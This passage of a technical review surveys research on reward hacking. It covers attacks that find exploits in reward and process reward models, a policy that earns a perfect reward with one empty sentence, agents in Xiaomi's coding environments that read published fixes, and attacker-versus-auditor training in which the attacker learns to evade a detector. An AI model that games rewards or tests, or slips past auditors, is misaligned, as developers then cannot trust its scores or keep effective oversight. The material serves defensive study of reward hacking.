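They then attacked three leading reward models. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the share of attacks that the annotators judged successful.

| Target | Synonym swaps | Overtrained policy | Adv-RM |
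|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Language model judges gave broadly similar figures, except that Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool judges too, in which case a single judge would miss many real exploits.

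The exploits differed between reward models. The Skywork model rewarded repetition of the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a list of exploits from one reward model may be of little use for auditing another.

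Disagreement between reward models was informative only when it was large. Its correlation with gold quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Strong disagreement can therefore point to exploits, but penalizing every small disagreement during training would mostly add noise.

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each response the attack finds with an ordinary response of above-average score and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF, but in the experiments with a gold model their best quality was only slightly higher.

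Nobody checks the labels on these pairs, which saves money but lets in mistakes. Annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the largest Nemotron model, and a similar rate here would make many training labels wrong or doubtful. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs also made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them.

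The procedure roughly triples the GPU time needed for training. An ordinary run took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Training an attacker takes as long as training a policy, so each round of attack and retraining adds another 224 hours, and two rounds bring the total to 672.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM discourages its attacker from exploiting any error that both reward models make. If both overrate a bad response, R₂ is high, which lowers the attacker's reward. In the table of invented cases, such a response gets a reward of −17, lower than the reward for a good response that both models score highly.

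Reward models trained on the same data are likely to share errors. In the experiments with a gold model, the target and the second model differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training examples. If the labels had favoured long answers, both models would have learned to favour them. The 100% success rate shows that the exploits the attacker found were real, but not what proportion of the target's exploits it found.

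Adding more reward models does not solve this if they share a bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors are unbiased, optimising against the average of n of them approaches the best achievable quality, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n. If they share a bias, the policy instead converges on whatever the biased average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a policy was trained on the combined reward from several evaluators, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then declined, while the combined reward kept climbing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) identifies related training data, architectures and preference labels as sources of shared errors. A second reward model that differs from the target in these respects should therefore make Adv-RM's blind spot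 smaller. A developer can also replace the second reward model with an auditor that learns during the search, as Beigi and colleagues do.

### What other attackers have found

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second reward model by looking only for obviously worthless text. The attacker writes ordinary text as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A fixed table then replaces each token with another, which turns the text into gibberish. The target scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to raise that score.

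The target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48 and random tokens −3.42. The trained attacker's gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A variant that used a different replacement table succeeded 97.6% of the time. In that variant, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a search limited to shorter responses would have missed the exploit.

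The attack ran without a KL penalty, so an ordinary training run may never reach such text. The gibberish scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this gain would offset the penalty for a total log ratio of up to about 263, or 0.13 per token. The starting model probably gives most of these tokens probabilities far too low to stay within that limit. Such exploits matter more when developers use a weak KL penalty or none.

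Adv-RM's repaired reward models may also be less robust than they appear. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test them against standard attacks. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, training a model against one kind of attack often left it open to others, and combining several kinds of training worked better. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is when the attacker has a small search budget. Their search tries 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 texts for each original. The failure of Adv-RM's attack after two rounds therefore shows only that this attacker has stopped finding exploits with this budget.

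### Attacks on process reward models

The reward models discussed so far score a whole response. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should make it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested this with increasingly strong attacks on two families of open models. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the solution's overall score is the score after its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, and the overall score is the lowest score of any step.

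They began by altering solutions in fixed ways. Rewording a solution barely changed its score from either the larger Skywork model or the Qwen model. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

Next they used the reward models' gradients to search for token strings that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens, optimised on eight solutions, raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377. The Qwen model's score fell slightly, so that model looked secure on this test.

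Finally, they trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, using only the process reward model's score as reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3–4% of the problems. With the Qwen model, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the Qwen model to penalize. The gradient search had missed this exploit because it only added text to existing solutions.

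Accuracy was low partly because the problems were hard, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model would mostly fail them anyway. The important result is that the reward rose so far without a matching gain in accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the rise against the Skywork model came from style. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore explains 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but it can't reflect much better reasoning because nearly all the answers were wrong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* addresses such weaknesses by training the step checker against an opponent.

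### Screening training environments

Developers can use similar searches when the reward comes from automatic tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company screened the coding environments it used to train two large models. Each environment contains a code repository, a task and tests. In early experiments, agents often looked up the published solution instead of working it out. When the task was to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, one agent installed a newer release and read the corrected code.

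Xiaomi first checked the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared the test results with its own assessment of each attempt. A passing solution the auditor considered wrong suggested the tests were too weak, and a failing one it considered right suggested they were too strict. If a task had a reference solution, the tests had to give the same correct results in eight reruns.

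Engineers then removed build logs, cached files and later versions of the code that might reveal an answer, and restricted network access. After this cleanup, a "hack agent" looked for remaining ways to cheat. Xiaomi gave it examples of known exploits and had it search for new ones. It found many that the company had not seen in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and kept rerunning the agent, which exposed further weaknesses, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

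A policy may discover new shortcuts as it learns, so Xiaomi continued the search after screening. It regularly audited the agents' work during training and used the findings to improve the environments. For many coding tasks, a grading model also compared 16 attempts at the same task and set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. Suppose a pass receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0, and eight of the 16 attempts pass, two of them by hacking. Before the correction, each hack scores 0.5 above the group's average reward, so training makes hacking more probable. Setting the reward for both hacks to zero lowers the average to 0.375 and puts each hack 0.375 below it, so training makes hacking less probable.

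Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes hacks the grader missed, and Xiaomi did not report a comparable run without these defences. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the share refers to all of them, 2% would mean about 500 hacks per step. Grading of all kinds cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

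### Choosing a method and deciding when to stop

Lists of known alterations require only the reward model's scores, so they suit routine comparisons between reward models or between versions of one. Generated explanations are more useful to a developer who has many scored responses and wants to know what drives the scores. If the reward model will guide reinforcement learning, a trained attacker is worth the effort because the policy will search for high scores in much the same way. If even a few problems have known answers, the developer should also run a short training trial against the reward model and track the true accuracy. Such a trial can reveal an error that every available reward model shares, and one revealed the Qwen model's weakness after the gradient search had failed.

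Xiaomi and Bukharin et al. both stopped when their attackers stopped succeeding. This rule's value depends on what share of exploits the attacker usually finds. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models trained on known exploits found only about 35% of 13 new types, even when told explicitly to look for them. Five independent searches at that rate would still miss a given exploit 12% of the time. Repeated searches by one model probably overlap, so the real figure would be higher. Switching to an attacker with a different starting model or a different second reward model is likely to reveal more than another round with the same attacker.

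A developer can measure how often an attacker finds exploits by planting some, for instance by leaving a solution file in some environments or training a known bias into a copy of the reward model. If the attacker misses many of these, its failure to find others is no reason to stop searching. The number of attempts also matters. After 128 consecutive failed attacks, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

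Even an incomplete search helps to set the audit rate in the inspection game. The most that any discovered exploit gains in reward over an honest answer is a minimum estimate of Ω, the policy's gain from misbehaving. The search may have missed a more valuable exploit, so it is safer to set the rate with some margin above what this estimate requires, and to raise it if audits during training find an exploit that gains more.

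## Training an attacker and an auditor against each other

Adv-RM's second reward model may share the target's errors, and it isn't trained during the attack. Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) instead uses an auditor trained on the attacker's responses. ARA has two stages. In the first, the attacker searches a frozen reward model for exploits while the auditor learns to recognise them. The second uses the trained auditor to correct the reward for a new policy.

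To run the first stage, a developer needs the reward model's weights, a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and a language model that already follows instructions. The attacker starts as a copy of this language model. It answers the prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the auditor estimates how likely each answer is to be genuine. The attacker is trained to produce answers that score highly and that the auditor rates as genuine. A labelling rule picks out the answers that are probably exploits, and the auditor is trained to distinguish these from known good responses.

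### What the auditor reads

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Just before that layer, the network represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in ARA. The score is typically a weighted sum of these activations. Two responses can have the same score but very different activations, so the activations contain information that the score doesn't.

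The auditor is a feed-forward network that takes the activations and outputs A, its estimated probability that the response is genuine. It has three or four hidden layers of 2,048 to 4,096 units and between 25 and 50 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the language models in the experiments. Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters did worse, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.76. Performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead uses a monitor that reads the policy's own activations and learns from synthetic text, with no trained attacker.

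### What the attacker maximises

The attacker trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise

J = E[R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)] − β · KL(attacker ‖ starting model)

R is the proxy reward, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The middle term penalizes responses that look suspicious. It is close to zero when the auditor rates a response as genuine and grows without limit as A approaches zero. A response with A = 0.9 loses 0.05 points, one with A = 0.5 loses 0.35, and one with A = 0.01 loses 2.3. The KL penalty keeps the attacker from drifting into high-scoring gibberish.

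Beigi and colleagues tried training the attacker on the reward that the second stage gives the policy, which multiplies R by a power of A. They also tried a penalty proportional to 1 − A. The table shows the reward each objective would give two invented answers, a good one with R = 2 and A = 0.9 and an exploit with R = 3.5 and A = 0.3. The last two columns are experimental results. Exploit yield is the share of the attacker's responses that were real exploits, and the final hacking rate is that of a policy trained with the resulting auditor.

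| Attacker's objective | Good answer | Exploit | Verified exploit yield | Final hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R + 0.5 log A | 1.95 | 2.90 | 0.71 | 36.4% |
| R − 0.5(1 − A) | 1.95 | 3.15 | 0.63 | 37.6% |
| R · A² | 1.62 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 39.8% |

Multiplying by A² makes the good answer worth five times as much as the exploit. This is the right incentive for a policy, but an attacker trained with it learns to write ordinary good answers instead of exploits. The choice of objective had a modest effect on the final policy, though, with a difference of 3.4 percentage points between the best and worst objectives.

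The logarithm also helps when the auditor catches nearly everything. Suppose one exploit gets A = 0.01 and a slightly subtler one gets A = 0.1, both with R = 3.5. The logarithmic objective scores the subtler exploit 1.15 points higher, while the other two objectives score it less than 0.05 higher. An attacker that keeps getting caught can therefore still learn which exploits are less obvious. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, use the same technique. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains that the generator usually maximises the logarithm of the discriminator's probability that an image is real, so that it can still learn when the discriminator is rarely wrong.

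Setting the weight λ too low or too high causes problems. At 0.1 the attacker does little to evade the auditor, and the auditor's average AUC over the three tasks falls from 0.82 to 0.75. At 1.0 the AUC is still 0.82 and the final policy hacks slightly less, but its helpfulness score drops from 78.6 to 73.9. This may be because an attacker trained with a heavy weight on evasion produces exploits that closely resemble good answers, and an auditor trained on those exploits starts to flag good answers too.

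### Labelling the attacker's responses

The auditor's good examples are the preferred responses from the preference data, which have been checked against a ground-truth measure for the task. Without this check, the auditor would learn the labellers' mistakes, including any bias toward padded answers.

The exploits are harder to label because the attacker sometimes writes a good answer. Beigi and colleagues therefore look for answers that gain reward in a different way from the preferred response. Let h be the activations for a response and ‖ ‖ the length of a vector. For each prompt they compute:

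- the preference direction, u = (h_preferred − h_rejected) / ‖h_preferred − h_rejected‖
- the alignment, C = u · (h_attacker − h_rejected) / ‖h_attacker − h_rejected‖
- the excess reward, G = max(0, (R_attacker − R_preferred) / |R_preferred − R_rejected|)
- the score, S = (1 − C) · G

C is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that both start at the rejected response, one pointing to the preferred response and the other to the attacker's. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. G is how much higher the attacker's response scores than the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A tiny constant in the denominators of C and G prevents division by zero. An attacker response becomes a training example of an exploit only if S is high enough.

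Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2, the rejected response 1 and the attacker's response 3.5. Then G = (3.5 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1.5. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and if C is 0.9, S is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

A toy reward model with two activations shows how responses with the same reward can have different values of C. Suppose the first activation tracks correctness and adds 0.5 points of reward per unit, and the second tracks length and adds 0.4. The preferred response is 2 units more correct than the rejected one and equally long, so it earns 1 more point. One attacker response is 1 unit more correct than the rejected response and 5 units longer. It gains 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 points, mostly from length, and its C is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Another is 3.6 units more correct and 1.75 units longer. It also gains 2.5 points, but its C is 0.9. Real activations seldom have such clear meanings,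 but the geometry is the same.

This filter is new in the revised paper. The February 2026 version also took its exploits from the attacker's responses but did not select them with S. In the revised paper, Beigi and colleagues compare auditors trained on exploits chosen in different ways:

| How the exploits were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.58 |
| Low alignment C only | 0.70 |
| All attacker responses, no filter | 0.74 |
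| High excess reward G only | 0.78 |
| Confirmed by the task's ground-truth measure | 0.80 |
| Full score S | 0.82 |

Choosing by C alone is worse than not filtering. An unusual direction is not very informative when the response gained no reward from it. G alone provides half of the improvement over no filter, and adding C raises the AUC by another 0.04. S oddly does better than ground truth, but the difference of 0.02 may be noise. The practical advantage of S is that it needs no ground truth for the attacker's responses.

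The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain. The February version, without S, reported AUCs of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming. The revised paper reports the same three figures for the auditor trained with S. If the filter adds 0.08, the earlier auditor should have scored lower. The February experiments used Llama-2-7B and the revised ablations appear to use Llama-3.1-8B, but a change of model would not normally leave all three figures identical.

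### When the preference direction misleads

The labelling rule assumes that good responses to a prompt differ from the rejected response in roughly the same direction as the preferred one does. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports this assumption by considering reward models whose score is a weighted sum of activations, w · h. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, which is w · (h_preferred − h_rejected). Learning from comparisons therefore means finding a direction w such that preferred responses tend to lie further along it than rejected ones.

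But Luo and colleagues also found many such directions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to the activation differences for 550,000 preference pairs. With a small reward model based on Gemma-2B, the first direction was 73.5% accurate on a general benchmark, against 73.3% for an ordinary trained score. Other directions were specialised. One picked the better response in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, against 69.0% for the ordinary score. Luck inflates such figures, because they are for the best of 100 directions on a test with fewer than a hundred or so examples per category. But if all 100 directions had been guessing, the best would have reached only about 65%.

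A single pair of responses is unlikely to show all of these directions. If the preferred response is more accurate than the rejected one, and the attacker writes an answer that is as accurate as the preferred response but much clearer, C may be low. If the reward model also scores the clearer answer higher, the rule could label it an exploit. The auditor would then learn to flag good answers as exploits when they improve on the preferred response in a new way.

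The rule can also make the opposite error, missing a real exploit, when the preferred response won for a bad reason. In the toy example, suppose the preferred response is no more correct than the rejected one but 2.5 units longer, which again gives it one extra point. The preference direction now points along length. The padded attacker response has C = 0.98, and its S falls from 1.2 to 0.03, so the rule discards it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses failures that stay aligned with the preference direction. This matters for padding and flattery because labellers often reward both. The ground-truth check on preferred responses should remove some of these pairs, but a padded answer that is correct can still pass.

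G also becomes very large when the preferred and rejected rewards are nearly tied, because it divides by the gap between them. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, the same excess of 1.5 points gives G = 15, so even a response with C = 0.9 has S = 1.5, higher than the clear exploit above. A developer might want to cap G or drop prompts with tiny gaps. In addition, C is not centred on zero, because both arrows start at the rejected response. If the three responses' activations varied independently and by similar amounts, C would average about 0.5, which would halve S compared with a perpendicular response.

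Another problem is that the exploits used for training all come from the attacker, while the good responses come from the preference data. Beigi and colleagues draw the prompts for both from the same distribution, so the auditor cannot rely on the topic, but it could still learn to recognise the attacker's general style. Adding good answers written by the attacker's starting model would reduce this risk.

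### The auditor's two losses

The auditor minimises a classification loss plus 0.1 times a contrastive loss. The classification loss is binary cross-entropy, −log A for a good response and −log(1 − A) for an exploit. With A = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the response is good and 2.30 if it is an exploit. This loss makes A usable as a probability, which the second stage needs.

The contrastive loss arranges the auditor's internal representation so that exploits lie near other exploits and good responses near other good ones. It comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it for classifying images. The auditor maps each response to a vector z of length 1, so the product z_i · z_j is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. For response i, the loss is the average, over all other responses s in the batch with the same label, of

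−log [ exp(z_i · z_s / τ_c) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ_c) ]

The sum runs over every other response a in the batch, and the temperature τ_c is 0.1. For an exploit in a batch with one other exploit, at a similarity of 0.8, and two good responses, at 0.6 and 0.2, the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶ + e²), or 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. The good response at 0.6 has e⁴, or 55, times the weight of the one at 0.2, so training mostly separates the exploit from the good response that the auditor is closest to confusing with it. The ratio would be only about 2 at a temperature of 0.5, and would exceed 600,000 at 0.03, where the more distant good response would have almost no effect.

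Averaging outside the logarithm, as Beigi and colleagues do, is the better choice when implementing this. Khosla and colleagues got 78.7% accuracy that way on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, but only 67.4% when they averaged inside the logarithm.

The average AUC was 0.82 with both losses, compared with 0.76 with the classification loss alone and 0.73 with the contrastive loss alone. The contrastive loss separates the classes but does not calibrate the probability A. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the AUC to 0.75, slightly below the result without it.

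### Keeping the two players in balance

Training two networks against each other often goes wrong. Pfau and Vinyals describe how one player can outpace the other until training gets stuck, or how the two can oscillate. They also list remedies that practitioners use with GANs and in reinforcement learning, and ARA uses three of them.

The first is to freeze a player that gets too far ahead. If the auditor catches everything, the attacker gets little useful feedback. If the auditor lags behind, it misses new exploits. For the first 200 steps, the auditor gets one update for every five attacker updates, which gives both players time to develop. After that, the developer tracks the average of A over the attacker's recent responses. The auditor trains only while this average is above 0.5, meaning that it classifies the attacker's responses as genuine more often than not, and otherwise stays frozen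 until the attacker catches up.

An average can hide a new exploit for a while. Suppose 60% of recent responses get A = 0.1 and the other 40% use a new exploit that gets 0.8. The average is 0.38, so the auditor stays frozen even though it misses the new exploit. This should correct itself, because the exploit avoids most of the penalty and so becomes more common with training. Once it accounts for more than about 57% of responses, the average passes 0.5 and the auditor starts training again.

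The second remedy is a replay buffer, which stores up to 1,000 earlier attacker responses to prevent the auditor from forgetting old exploits. Without it, if the attacker switched from padding to flattery, the auditor would train only on flattery and might lose its ability to detect padding. The attacker could then switch back. A response enters the buffer only if its S is above one threshold and the auditor's A is above another, so the buffer holds probable exploits that the auditor got wrong. When the buffer is full, the system removes responses that the auditor now catches easily. Each training batch mixes fresh responses with stored ones, favouring the stored ones that the auditor still rates as most genuine. This approximates fictitious play, a method from game theory in which a player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour instead of its latest move.

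The third is a slowly updated copy of the auditor, often called a target network. The attacker's objective uses A from this copy, which keeps the attacker from adapting to every temporary quirk of the auditor. At each update, the copy keeps 99.5% of its own parameters and takes 0.5% from the current auditor. After a sudden change in the auditor, the copy needs about 138 updates to move halfway to the new parameters.

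Pfau and Vinyals found two of these remedies less useful for GANs. With a replay buffer, they could not get correct samples even for simple distributions. They considered target networks inapplicable because in reinforcement learning these networks stabilise a value estimate that depends on itself, and a discriminator's estimate does not depend on itself. Neither point counts strongly against ARA. A GAN has to end with a good generator, whereas ARA can discard the attacker as long as the auditor has learned enough. ARA also uses its target network for a different purpose, to slow changes in the attacker's objective. The earlier results on mixed equilibria still apply, though, and these remedies do not guarantee that training will settle.

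### Settings, cost and access

Beigi and colleagues varied one setting at a time. The table shows the auditor's average AUC at the lowest and highest values they tried for each setting. At the default values, the average AUC was 0.82.

| Setting | Default | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's KL weight β | 0.1 | 0.05: AUC 0.79 | 0.2: AUC 0.81 |
| Attacker updates per auditor update | 5 | 3: AUC 0.78 | 10: AUC 0.79 |
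| Initial steps on a fixed schedule | 200 | 0: AUC 0.77 | 400: AUC 0.82 |
| Average A above which the auditor trains | 0.5 | 0.4: AUC 0.78 | 0.7: AUC 0.80 |
| Replay buffer size | 1,000 | 250: AUC 0.77 | 2,000: AUC 0.82 |
| Share of itself the slow copy keeps | 0.995 | 0.990: AUC 0.80 | 0.999: AUC 0.82 |
| Contrastive temperature | 0.1 | 0.03: AUC 0.74 | 0.5: AUC 0.75 |

Too small a buffer or no initial phase hurts the auditor more than too large a buffer or too long a phase, so a developer who is unsure is safer choosing a larger buffer and a longer phase. Updating the auditor too often is about as harmful as updating it too rarely. The ablation tables have no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The results show how to set the replay buffer and the slow copy, but not whether the system needs them, because no run removes either one entirely.

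The attacker's remaining settings are a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 128, four PPO epochs per batch, and a clipping ratio of 0.2, which limits how much one update can change the attacker. The published list of settings omits the two thresholds for the replay buffer, the share of stored responses in each batch, and the number of recent responses used to compute the average of A. Anyone replicating the work would probably have to tune these.

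Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, or 576 GPU hours. Beigi and colleagues used three random seeds but do not specify whether the 72 hours cover one seed or all three, or whether they include both stages. The auditor adds little computation because it is small and uses activations that the reward model computes anyway. Most of the computation goes into training the attacker and generating its responses.

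The method requires access to the reward model's activations, so a developer can't use it with a model that only returns scores through an outside company's interface, or with a unit test or answer checker, which has no activations. The labelling rule requires a preferred and a rejected response for every prompt the attacker answers, and the good examples require some ground truth. The reward model also has to stay frozen. If the developer retrains it to repair the exploits the attacker found, its activations change, and the auditor may need retraining as well.

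## Testing whether the auditor detects exploits

After the first stage of training, the developer must decide whether to trust the frozen auditor to correct rewards. Tests of the auditor should focus on high-scoring responses, where the reward score does not help detect exploits.

### Responses matched on reward

Beigi and colleagues ran such a test on their 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with rewards above 0.85. They also prompted GPT-4 to score each response from 0 (probably an exploit) to 1 (probably genuine). The table shows the average scores.

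| Detector | Exploits | Genuine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The reward model's activations therefore contain a lot of information about exploits that its score lacks. The auditor's lead over GPT-4 is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 had no training on these exploits and the gap depends on how extreme a detector's scores are as well as on how well it ranks. Moving every GPT-4 score halfway towards 0.5 would have halved its gap to 0.22 without changing its ranking.

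The auditor's average scores, 0.82 for genuine responses and 0.19 for exploits, do not determine its AUC. If every genuine response scored 0.82 and every exploit 0.19, the AUC would be 1. If the auditor gave only scores of 0 and 1, it would have given a 1 to 82% of genuine responses and 19% of exploits, for an AUC of about 0.82. That happens to be the AUC that Beigi and colleagues report for sycophancy and their average over the three tasks.

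The error rates are harder to reconcile with that figure. For sycophancy, the revised paper gives a false-positive rate of 6.8% and a false-negative rate of 8.6%, so the auditor correctly classifies 93.2% of genuine responses and 91.4% of exploits at the chosen threshold. For a random genuine response and a random exploit, the chance that both are classified correctly is 0.932 × 0.914, or 0.85. The auditor necessarily ranks such a pair correctly, so the AUC must be at least 0.85, even if the auditor ranks every other pair incorrectly. If it guesses when both responses fall on the same side of the threshold, the AUC is 0.92.

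The length and code-gaming figures have the same problem, so the error rates and the AUCs probably come from different test sets. Beigi and colleagues do not say which test set produced the error rates, or whether a "positive" is an exploit or a genuine response. The error rates may come from an easier set, so developers cannot rely on them for exploits that closely resemble good answers.

### How many flags are right

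Even if the error rates are accurate, the value of a flag depends on how common exploits are. With h for the share of exploits the auditor catches, f for its false-positive rate and π for the share of responses that are exploits, the share of flags that are right is

hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies the sycophancy error rates to 10,000 responses.

| Exploits among responses | Exploits flagged | Good responses flagged | Flags that are right |
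|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 673 | 12% |
| 5% | 457 | 646 | 41% |
| 26% | 2,376 | 503 | 83% |
| 68% | 6,215 | 218 | 97% |

The rate in the last row is close to the share of sycophantic answers after ordinary training. If "positive" in the paper means a genuine response, the two error rates swap, and the figures for 1% and 26% become 10% and 79%.

If the auditor succeeds in discouraging exploits, a growing share of its flags will fall on genuine responses. When 1% of responses are exploits, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct. Even if the auditor cleared all 500 genuine responses in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. It would have to clear about 3,000 without an error to support a claim of 0.1%.

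The share of flagged responses is also a poor estimate of the share of exploits, because the auditor would flag 6.8% of responses even if none were exploits. A developer can correct for this by estimating the share of exploits as (q − f)/(h − f), where q is the share of all responses flagged, h is the share of exploits flagged, and f is the share of non-exploits flagged. If the auditor flags 26% of responses, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.068)/(0.914 − 0.068), or about 23%. The correction works only if the error rates measured in the test still hold for the new responses.

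### Cues that give the answer away

A detector can also do well on a test by learning a cue unrelated to exploitation. In ARA, the labelling rule could provide such a cue, because the score S, which selects the exploits for training, depends on the same activations that the auditor reads. If S also selected the exploits for testing, an auditor could get a high AUC by learning to reproduce S, including its mistakes.

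This is unlikely to explain the matched test. In the February version of the paper, the test exploits were "known hacked responses", and Beigi and colleagues had not yet introduced S. Matching the two groups on reward also makes the reward itself much less useful for telling them apart.

A stricter control is a reversed test set, made up of cases that the labelling rule mislabels. It would include good responses with a high S, such as an answer much clearer than the preferred one. It would also include exploits with a low S, such as a padded answer to a prompt where the preferred response also won by padding. Labels would have to come from ground truth. An auditor that had only learned the rule would rank this set backwards, with an AUC below 0.5. An AUC well above 0.5 would be good evidence that the auditor had learned something about exploits themselves.

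The auditor could still do well on the matched test by recognising the style of the preference data, which supplied the genuine responses for both training and testing. A developer can check for this by testing whether the auditor rates good answers from the attacker's starting model as much more suspicious than equally good ones from the preference data.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) shows how strong such cues can be. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of AI agents solving command-line tasks. The dataset's hacking examples came from agents that had been told to hack, and the instruction was visible in the transcripts. A simple classifier that used only the words in an agent's first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97. Terminal-Wrench also includes transcripts that a language model rewrote to remove the instruction and the agents' explicit references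 to hacking. Belenky and colleagues searched 3,632 of these with another model and dropped the 34% that still revealed that the agent had been told to hack, for instance by mentioning an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They also kept each task entirely within either the training set or the test set, so that a detector couldn't benefit from memorizing tasks.

### Exploits the auditor has not trained on

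To see how well an auditor detects unfamiliar exploits, Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind of exploit and tested it on the others. The table shows the AUCs from the February version.

| Trained on | Tested on sycophancy | Tested on length | Tested on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An auditor trained on sycophancy detects padding almost as well as one trained on padding, and the reverse is nearly true. Neither does much better than guessing on code gaming. The AUC averages 0.64 over the six combinations with an unfamiliar exploit. That is a more realistic estimate of performance on a new kind of exploit than the 0.82 for familiar ones.

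Beigi and colleagues also plotted the reward model's activations with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping nearby points together. Sycophantic and padded responses occupied nearly the same region, and code gaming formed a separate cluster nearby. They suggest that sycophancy and padding both imitate surface signs of helpfulness. The subject matter could also explain the pattern, since programs look very different from conversation. Testing the auditor on a second kind of exploit within programming, such as flattering reviews of bad code, would help separate these explanations.

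Exploitation transferred between tasks more than detection did. Attackers trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, and attackers trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding tasks, up from 4.2%. An auditor trained only on code gaming would therefore face a lot of new sycophancy, which it detects with an AUC of just 0.62. However, on their own tasks, these attackers have exactly the same hacking rates as policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment may have used ordinary policies instead of attackers trained to evade an auditor.

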